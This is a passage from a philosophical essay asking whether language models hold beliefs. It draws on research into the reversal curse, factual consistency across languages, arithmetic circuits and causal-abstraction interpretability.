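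GPT-4 failed to name the son but did not deny that he was Tom Cruise, so its case differs somewhat from Pierre's. The two questions also have different answers, although both answers follow from one fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that exchanging the two names in a statement does not always produce a valid inverse. A stricter test would use yes-or-no questions that must have the same answer, such as "Is Mary Lee Pfeiffer a parent of Tom Cruise?" and "Is Tom Cruise a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer?"

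The results for the invented facts are evidence against a simple failure of retrieval. When Berglund and colleagues reversed the question, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same training set. If GPT-3 had stored the fact in a form it could use in both directions, we would expect the right name to be at least slightly more probable than a random one.

But it would also be odd to say that GPT-3 believed that Daphne Barrington is the director but not that the director is Daphne Barrington. Even under Moschovakis's strict criterion, the order of the two sides of an identity makes no difference. Transparent Intensional Logic does distinguish the two orders, but a person who understood both sentences would hardly accept one and doubt the other.

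Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that a model that works with ordinary names forms one representation of a person when it reads the name and another when it predicts the name, and fails to connect the two. That would make the model more like Pierre, because it would have two separate ways of representing Daphne Barrington, as he has two of London. Wang and Sun also trained small transformers on facts in which a single learned embedding stood for each person, in place of a name made of several tokens. These models did learn to reverse facts that they had seen in one direction, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that the right answer always came first.

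*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this conjecture. Ma and colleagues added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about whom Alice married, but they require the model to predict her name after reading it. A model with a billion parameters then answered up to 50 per cent of reversed questions, compared with almost none before. Ma and colleagues also prove that such sentences can make a one-layer transformer reverse facts. The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so it doesn't explain how a model would learn that the two relations are inverses.

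### The reversal curse in newer models

The curse is much weaker in recent commercial models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts. They asked each question eight times and used two separate standards:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the missing part in at least one of two tasks that begin with the original Wikipedia text.
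- It *knows* the fact if it passes all four of a set of questions, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

A model passes a question if it gets more than half of the gradable answers right. Under the second standard, a model that always answers in one direction and never in the other does not count as knowing the fact, so this standard rules out a fine-grained reading by definition.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded between 95 and 98 per cent of the facts. Without writing out any reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. Reasoning reduced this gap from 9 percentage points to 2. It also helped the models designed to reason recall between 40 and 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. Since each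 question required only one fact, Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve what it has already stored.

This is good evidence for the retrieval reading. It also tells against the view that these models have no settled beliefs, because it made no significant difference whether a question followed Wikipedia's wording closely or used more natural phrasing. (The comparison was between overall patterns of performance, so the answers on individual facts could still have changed.)

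Calderon and colleagues also report that reversed questions were no harder than the originals when they were multiple-choice. They take this to show that the models have learned the association in both directions, but a model that had learned only one direction could also answer these questions. If it could only go from a band to the club where it first played, it could try each band on the list. Similarly, a telephone directory sorted by name is little use for finding out whose number you have, but if someone suggests four names, you can look up each one. Reasoning might help for the same reason, if the model thinks of some candidates and then checks them in the direction it knows.

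Researchers could separate the two explanations by implanting invented facts in one direction and then asking a multiple-choice question in the other. If the model picks the right name, they could interfere with the forward link from that name. The model would then fail if it had been checking each option, but would still succeed if it had a separate link in the reverse direction.

### One fact in several languages

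A model that answers differently in different languages resembles Pierre's case more closely, because its two answers can be incompatible. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025) tested eight models on questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, translating each question into the other 11. A model that had learned a fact from the original article had to recall it in a language in which it had probably never read it. The models often failed, even when they could answer in the original language.

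One example comes from a Hindi article that gives the founding year of an organisation called Kreeda Bharti as 1992. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in Hindi but often gave the wrong year in Hebrew. It might have no access to the fact in Hebrew, or it might have the same favourite answer in both languages and be less sure of it in Hebrew. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, found a way to tell these apart. If the model is only less sure, then on their account an answer that has probability *pᵢ* in the original language has this probability in the other:

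*qᵢ* = *pᵢ*^γ / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^γ, with γ between 0 and 1.

A smaller γ makes the probabilities more even but leaves their order the same. Suppose that in Hindi the year 1992 has a probability of 90 per cent and ten other years have 1 per cent each. If γ is 1/2, the probability of 1992 in Hebrew is only about 49 per cent, while each of the other years has about 5 per cent. A single answer in Hebrew will be wrong about half the time, but the most common of many answers will almost certainly be 1992. If the model has no access to the fact in Hebrew, asking many times will instead confirm that the most common answers in the two languages are different years.

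Piratla and colleagues drew ten answers to each question in each language from five models, among them GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. As they combined more answers, the results in different languages became more similar. They estimate that greater uncertainty accounts for the differences on about 90 per cent of the ECLeKTic questions. This figure may be too high, because it depends on whether the answers' numerical representations had similar averages, and two sets of answers can have similar averages even when their most common answers differ. Still, we would not expect this convergence from a model like Pierre, who would never say in English that London is pretty, however often we asked.

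A model's top answer isn't always clear. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash always gave 1986 as the year Kreeda Bharti began when it used the highest-scoring token at each step. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, its answers averaged 1991.7.

Names seem to cause much of the trouble. Keeping the names in a question in their original language and translating the rest removed 60 to 70 per cent of the drop in accuracy for Gemini 2.0 models. Pierre would behave similarly, since he would presumably agree, in English, that "Londres" is pretty. But the original name might just be a better reminder. To find out, one could compare a prompt stating that the Hindi and Hebrew names refer to the same organisation with a prompt that uses the Hindi name in an unrelated sentence. If both prompts help equally, the model needed a reminder, but if only the first one helps, the model is more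 like Pierre.

Researchers have also looked inside some older models. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, and it answered "Toronto" in Chinese. But when they converted the activations at each layer into scores for tokens, "Ottawa" ranked highly in the middle layers, in English. They found similar failures for other facts in LLaMA2 and in BLOOM, a smaller model.

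To test whether the last layers caused the errors, the researchers replaced most of those layers' computation with a simple learned formula. Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent for LLaMA2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 per cent for BLOOM. This was a net reduction in errors of only about 15 per cent in each model, so either the formula corrects the last layers imperfectly or many errors start earlier. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) describes both late errors, in which a model mistranslates its English answer, and earlier ones, in which it never forms the right English answer.

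For "Toronto", the retrieval reading seems better than the others, because the right answer was available inside the model but did not reach the output. If a fact never appears in the middle layers when the question is in Chinese, we would need the other tests.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly sampled answers from four later models, including Llama 4 Maverick, and found that they were still systematically unstable across languages. It compared whole distributions of answers, so two languages could count as different just because answers were spread more evenly in one of them. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model's most common answer changed with the language.

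Training can make a model's answers agree more without producing anything like a general belief. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The gains from the method that increased consistency most did not carry over to open-ended questions. If a model's answers match in only one format, we have some reason to doubt that a single belief explains them.

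Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, and that current models' beliefs may be underdetermined. If so, a model that says "Ottawa" in one conversation and "Toronto" in another may have believed each answer when it gave it. To test this, researchers could ask both questions in one conversation and then ask the model to plan a visit to the Canadian parliament. A model with one settled belief should give the same city throughout, in both languages.

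### Equivalent problems in mathematics

All mathematical truths have the same intension, because they are true in every possible world, so tests that use mathematics need a narrower definition of equivalence. A useful test has to use problems that differ only by a short, familiar step, such as 36 + 59 and 59 + 36, or 36 + 59 and a word problem asking for the total price of a pen and a pad that cost those amounts.

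A changed answer is weak evidence about belief if the model often makes mistakes anyway. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of sums right. If its mistakes on a sum and on the reversed sum were independent, it would get exactly one of the two right in about 31 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.805 × 0.195). We would not say that a person who made careless mistakes at this rate had different beliefs about the two sums. Before saying this of a model, we should see more disagreement than its error rate predicts, and in a consistent direction, as with the child who adds by counting on from the first number.

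Feucht and colleagues came close to a test of this kind when they asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about months. When the model reached the right total but failed to turn it into a month, the failure was much like reaching "Ottawa" and answering "Toronto". The error came in a later step that a plain addition problem doesn't need. "No belief" would be a poor description of that failure, because the model had the sum right.

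### When a difference in route becomes a difference in answers

Suppose one model has a list that leads from each person to their mother, and another has links it can follow in both directions. Both give the same answers to questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only the second can answer questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's child?" The models are answer-equivalent only if we leave out the second kind of question. When we include it, we can say that only the second model believes that Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's child, and even an interpretationist could agree, because the models' answers now differ.

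GPT and BERT models are a similar case. GPT models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, while BERT learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT did not show the reversal curse, as GPT models do. The reversed questions therefore revealed a difference that questions in the original order could have missed.

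But an engineer could give the first model a second list, from mothers to children. The two models would then agree on reversed questions too, although the first would store each fact as two separate entries and the second as a single link. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, suggest that some training methods that overcome the reversal curse work rather like adding the second list. They trained BERT-style and GPT-style models by hiding parts of each fact. On their simplest test, the BERT-style model answered 100 per cent of reversed questions correctly and the GPT-style model 99.5 per cent. On questions about invented celebrities, they answered 86.4 and 45.0 per cent correctly. When training never hid the first name in a fact, the model never had to predict that name from the rest, and accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero.

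Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for a fact and for its reverse. The two states were far apart in both types of model, and a simple classifier could not detect any distinctive step from one to the other. They infer that each model stored two entries for the fact. The two types of model also seemed to organise these entries differently, although the distance measurements and the classifier gave conflicting results about which type grouped facts more by subject. The evidence is limited, since the distances came from only 20 facts and the classifier could have missed a more complicated link.

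If they are right, two models can pass the same reversal test with differently organised entries, and neither needs a single state for the fact. We could try to tell a model with two lists from one with two-way links by teaching each a new fact in one direction only, without hiding any words. The model with two-way links should be able to reverse the fact at once, while the other would need to be taught the reverse direction too. This is again a difference in answers, if we count the answers a model would give after learning something new.

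An engineer could make the idealised Clock and Pizza networks match in every score. If we then connected each to the same program for reading questions, they would also respond identically to "10 + 39", "39 + 10" and the same sum in Hindi or Hebrew. We couldn't work out from their answers to any set of equivalent questions, however large, which network was adding angles and which was averaging points.

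## Whether a trained network has one definite program

When we say that one network adds angles and another averages points, we assume that each network has a procedure that the description can get right or wrong. The two adding machines have procedures because somebody designed them. Because nobody designed a trained network's procedure, people sometimes conclude that the network has no fixed program. "No fixed program" can mean at least four different things.

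### Four senses of "no fixed program"

Saying that a trained network has no definite program may mean only that nobody wrote the program. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) quotes the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky as saying that a network's connection strengths play the role of a program, and that many networks "program themselves" during training. A procedure that nobody wrote can still be definite, just as a child who finds her own way of adding has a method.

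The phrase may also mean that the model computes its answers differently for different inputs. Researchers usually look for one circuit per task, but *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from different variants of one task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. This suggests that a model doesn't process every example of a task in the same way. It could still be running one program, just as a single program can look up sums of single digits and use carrying for all other sums.

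A network may also run several routes at once. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, one path estimates a sum while another finds its last digit. Other routes may serve as backups, so that when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this the Hydra effect. A definite program can also have parallel steps and backups, but they make it harder to tell which route an answer depended on.

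Finally, sampling can vary the written steps. A model asked twice to add 36 and 59 in writing might carry the first time and round 59 up to 60 the second. The weights and the text so far fix the probability of each possible next token, so only the draw is random. A program that makes random choices at certain points is still a definite program. But a report that correctly describes the written steps in one run may be wrong about the next.

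All four senses are therefore compatible with a definite computation. The weights, the text so far and the random draws fully determine the network's arithmetic. But this computation is far more detailed than a belief report. "It believes the sum is 95 because it believes the sum is near 92 and ends in 5" mentions two intermediate results, while the network performs billions of multiplications and additions. We need to know when such a report is true of the computation.

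### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that an algorithm describes a network if we can match the algorithm's variables with parts of the network so that intervening on a variable and intervening on its matching part have corresponding effects.

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of items and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain two matching items or both contain two different ones. One algorithm for this has two inner variables:

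- B₁ is 1 if the first two items match, and 0 if they don't.
- B₂ is 1 if the last two items match, and 0 if they don't.
- The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂, and "no" otherwise.

Now take a small network, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues describe. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and it has four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

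Its output is y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|, and we read 0 as "yes" and 1 as "no". We match B₁ with the pair h₁ and h₂, counting B₁ as 1 when the two units are equal, and match B₂ with h₃ and h₄ in the same way. To test the match:

1. Run both on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. In the algorithm, B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so the answer is "no". In the network, h₃ = 1 and the other hidden units are 0, so y = 1, which also means "no".
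2. Run both on 0, 0, 0, 0. Now B₂ = 1, and h₃ and h₄ are both 0.
3. Run both on 1, 1, 1, 0 again, but hold B₂, h₃ and h₄ at their values from Step 2. The algorithm now has B₁ = B₂ and answers "yes". The network has y = 0, which also means "yes".

The same agreement holds for every input and for every such swap, whether we replace B₁, B₂ or both. The general condition is

τ(Run(*Lᵢ*)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

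Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is an intervention on the network, and ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. So we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or make the matching intervention on the algorithm. The activation patching that Kantamneni and Tegmark used on GPT-J is an intervention of this kind. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) brings activation patching and many other techniques under one theory.

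The test separates the column adder from the table. Suppose an algorithm has one variable, U, for the sum of the units and another, T, for the sum of the tens, and returns U + T. For 36 + 59, U is 15 and T is 80, so the algorithm returns 95. If we replace U with 8, its value for 36 + 52, the algorithm returns 88. If we make the same replacement in the column adder, it writes 8, carries nothing, and also returns 88. The table has no part to match with U, since it goes straight from a row and a column to a cell.

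Trained networks seldom match a program so neatly. When researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs of items, they found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂ directly. They did find a match after rotating the space of a hidden layer's activations, that is, describing the same activations with new coordinates, each a mixture of several neurons. In large models the match is usually also imperfect, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on these models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction.

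### Several algorithms in one network

The definition does not imply that only one algorithm will match. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in various ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They counted 56 algorithms that build XOR from up to three layers of such steps.

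They started from the network and looked for circuits that still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 such circuits and 45,543 ways to interpret the circuits' neurons as logical steps, or about 536 per circuit. They also started from two of the algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that passed the intervention test perfectly. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

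One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is a + b, where each input is 0 or 1. If we count any activation above 0 as "true", the neuron computes "a or b". If we count only 2 as "true", it computes "a and b". These interpretations don't really conflict, because the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and each interpretation keeps part of that information.

The large totals also overstate the problem for belief reports in other ways. Many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that doesn't matter to a belief report. The circuit search is also weak evidence of how the whole network works, since a part that can give the right answer alone may not produce the answer when the other parts are present. But two algorithms with different intermediate steps also passed the intervention test, which doesn't have that weakness.

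In further experiments, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median number of matches from the intervention test rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers, but the reduction was no longer significant beyond four functions. A language model is much larger than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so we can't predict from the toy results which effect will prevail.

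*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports similar problems in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. In a model with very many connections, different sets of connections will contribute almost the same total to each option's score. A small difference in the scores won't change the answer if the top option has a clear lead.

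It is less clear whether different circuits carry out different computations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation, but the circuits it tested were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Confident answers may therefore be better candidates for reports about how the model reached them.

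### Maps that do the work themselves

The maps so far have been fairly simple, but a complicated map can make a system match an algorithm that it doesn't seem to use. Suppose a third adding machine has two registers. For 36 + 59, it adds the units and stores 15 in the first register. It also looks up the whole sum in the 10,000-cell table and stores 95 in the second. It returns the contents of the second register and never uses the first.

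This machine appears to work by lookup, but we can redescribe it so that it passes every intervention test for column addition. If *u* and *a* are the contents of its registers, we can define U = *u* and T = *a* − *u*. For 36 + 59, this gives U = 15 and T = 80, as in the column algorithm. To replace U with 8 while leaving T alone, we have to put 8 in the first register and 88 in the second. The machine then returns 88, as the algorithm requires, but only because we worked out 88 ourselves and put it there. Geiger and colleagues give an example with the same structure for the two pairs of items.

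Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, this can be done for almost any network. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
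- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

Any algorithm for the task then matches the network perfectly under some map, at least for swaps that use values some input could produce. Roughly, the activations at each layer contain enough information to recover the input, so a complicated enough map can recover it, run the algorithm, and produce activations that make the later layers output the algorithm's answer.

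The theorem applies to every network that meets its conditions, so two such networks that give the same answers will match the same algorithms if both are large enough. If matching an algorithm under some map were all that a true report required, no report about how these networks compute their answers could be true of one and false of the other. The theorem's assumptions exclude some networks, however. It requires a network to distinguish 10 + 39 from 39 + 10, and the Pizza network with constant attention may not, because it receives little more than the sum of its two embeddings.

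Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With flexible maps, the algorithm matched perfectly even in models with random weights, which could not do the task. These models don't meet the theorem's last assumption, so the proof doesn't cover this result. In a small network with random weights, flexible maps made the algorithm for the two pairs of items match more than 80 per cent of the time.

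### Putnam, Searle and the rock

These results revive an older argument. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a simple view of computation, almost anything implements any program. Suppose a program goes through states A, B and C. A rock warming in the sun also goes through a series of physical states. If we label the first three A, B and C, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order.

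The usual reply is that matching a program's sequence of states once isn't enough to implement it. The system must also be one that would have followed the program in cases that didn't arise, such as when the input is different. Chalmers argued in 1996 that the program's state must also have several components, each realised by its own part of the system. The labels on the rock meet neither condition.

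Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem is a stronger version of the argument, because the maps it provides give the right results under interventions. It is also narrower, since it applies only to networks that already give the right answers, and not to rocks. But those networks are exactly the ones we want to tell apart using reports of how they reach their answers.

The argument also bears on what a network's internal states represent. If a state's content depends partly on how the network uses it, then the role of units h₃ and h₄ in the algorithm is part of why they represent whether the last two items match. But if every algorithm for a task matches the network under some map, the network has too many such roles, and we could ascribe almost any intermediate belief to it.

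### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Some evidence supports this choice. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a linear map worked better as the model learned the task, whereas a flexible one worked almost perfectly from the start. The linear map therefore seems to have reflected something the model learned in training. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Their linear maps also sometimes did better than the model itself.

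Linear maps may also miss real matches, since researchers have found small networks that store sequences in non-linear ways. They can still produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates a variable in the algorithm. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

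We could instead restrict what counts as a good match. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each variable its own separate parts of the system, checking for influences that the map leaves out, and changing several variables at once. It says these measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. Giving each variable its own parts would exclude our redescription of the machine with two registers, because T depends on both registers and the first is already assigned to U. But the theorem holds despite this restriction, because it recodes the activations before dividing them up. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) likewise notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable.

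Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept that the network implements all these algorithms. Even a strange map lets us control the network, because it shows which changes will produce which answers. But Geiger and colleagues deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child really compares the two pairs of items, she should succeed when we replace the pictures with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart.

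Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their flexible maps. Maps trained on sentences with one set of names often gave the wrong result on sentences with other names. The researchers accept that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of research, and they describe the maps in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the known cases in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones.

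We can test reports with "because" by repeating the earlier fault, which makes a machine add 6 and 9 to get 14. The column adder then returned 94 for 36 + 59, but the machine with two registers still returns 95, because the fault affects only the register that it never uses. If that machine added by columns, the fault should have changed its answer. We can fit our redescription to this result only by saying that T changed from 80 to 81 at the same moment, though nothing happened to the tens. So the redescription passes the tests defined in its own terms but predicts the wrong effect for an ordinary fault. This seems a good reason to reject the report that the machine believes that 36 + 59 = 95 because it believes that 6 + 9 = 15.

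This test is harder to apply to a network, because a network isn't divided into registers. Changing a single weight may alter many features at once. Restrictions on the map can therefore rule out the worst matches, but no one has found a set that always leaves exactly one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we need a single algorithm. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics to describe the same motions, and the two make identical predictions. If two algorithms are equally good for predicting and controlling a network, we may have no reason to choose between them.

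### Whether a network has separate beliefs at all

Belief reports that use "because" assume that one of a network's beliefs can contribute to another. Ramsey and colleagues argue that some networks have no such beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls theirs the most widely debated argument that uses neural networks to conclude that there are no beliefs.

They begin with the common-sense assumption behind the example of Ann's umbrella, that beliefs are separate states that have meaning and can have effects independently of each other. They call this assumption propositional modularity and apply it to inferences as well as actions. In their example, Inspector Clouseau knows the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If he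 concludes that the butler is lying, then on the common-sense view there is usually a fact about which belief he used, or whether he used both.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not among the 16. They trained Network B on the same statements and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra statement. In each network, nearly every weight helps store many statements, and many weights contribute to every answer. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information that dogs have fur played a part in some other answer.

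They conclude that if human memory works like these networks, and the networks are not just a way of implementing some more conventional model, then people have no beliefs.

They discuss the objection that such a network might store statements separately in a way nobody has noticed. They concede that this is possible and that finding such storage would seriously undermine their argument, but say the critic has to show that it is likely. Research on language models has since provided some of this evidence. The experiment that swapped Haiku's Texas features for California ones shows that it does make sense to ask whether a step through Texas contributed to an answer. Large networks also seem less holistic than Network A. Network A has only four hidden units, so each one is likely to matter for every answer, whereas GPT-J could still do most sums with only a tiny fraction of its neurons working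 normally.

Ramsey and colleagues could reply that the Texas features are at most part of a judgement and not a standing belief, because they are active only while the model processes a suitable prompt. They consider the proposal that a standing belief is a disposition to produce a certain pattern of activation, but object that in Network A these dispositions are not separable, so one can't have an effect while another has none. Researchers can test whether this is also true of a language model. To show that its dispositions are separable, they would have to remove its information that Dallas is in Texas and leave its other information about Texas intact.

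An interpretationist would also deny that common sense requires a separate state for each belief. Then Network A could believe, in the loose sense, that dogs have fur. This reply works better for reports of what someone believes than for reports that use "because". If nothing in Clouseau's head distinguishes using his belief about the hotel from using his belief about the train, we can still say that he has both beliefs, but we can't say which one led him to suspect the butler.

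### Four ways to treat reports about routes

One option is to make such reports relative to a level of description. Two networks can then compute an answer in the same way at one level and differently at another, as with Clock and Pizza. This seems harmless, since a report with "because" often indicates its own level. "Because it believes that 6 + 9 = 15" requires an internal result that stands for 15, whether the system got that result from a table or by counting. But specifying a level doesn't help when two algorithms at the same level match one network, as in the XOR experiment.

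In those cases we could call the report indeterminate. A report would be true if it held on every acceptable map, false if it held on none, and otherwise neither. This avoids choosing one map arbitrarily, but the classification then depends on which maps we accept. If we accept all of them, almost every report about a network's intermediate steps is indeterminate, by Sutter and colleagues' theorem. If we accept only maps that carry over to new cases and correctly predict the effects of faults, many more reports will be true or false.

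A stricter option is to accept a report about a route only where the route is stable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of individual neurons differed between unrelated tasks, but were not consistent across examples of the same task. Given that result, the stricter option would let us say little about how a model does a task in general, though we might still be able to say how it reached one answer. A person who adds by carrying on Monday and by rounding on Tuesday has no single method, but there is still a fact about how she added on each day. Stability therefore seems a reasonable requirement for a general claim such as "It adds by carrying", but too strong for a claim about one answer, such as "It reached 95 this time by carrying".

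Alternatively, belief reports could ignore routes altogether. The plain report that a system believes that 36 + 59 = 95 would then avoid all these problems, because it would remain true whichever algorithm we matched with the network. But we could no longer use reports with "because" to explain why a fault changes one adding machine's answers but not the other's.

Different options can hold for different reports. Plain reports can be independent of the route a model takes to its answer, while reports with "because" depend on it and are sometimes indeterminate. Given the suppression experiments, the report about how Haiku reached 95 is a fairly strong candidate for being true. But the features it relies on come from one trained substitute for the model's layers, and another substitute might have suggested different steps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls it an open question whether circuits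 made of features are any more unique than circuits made of a network's own components.
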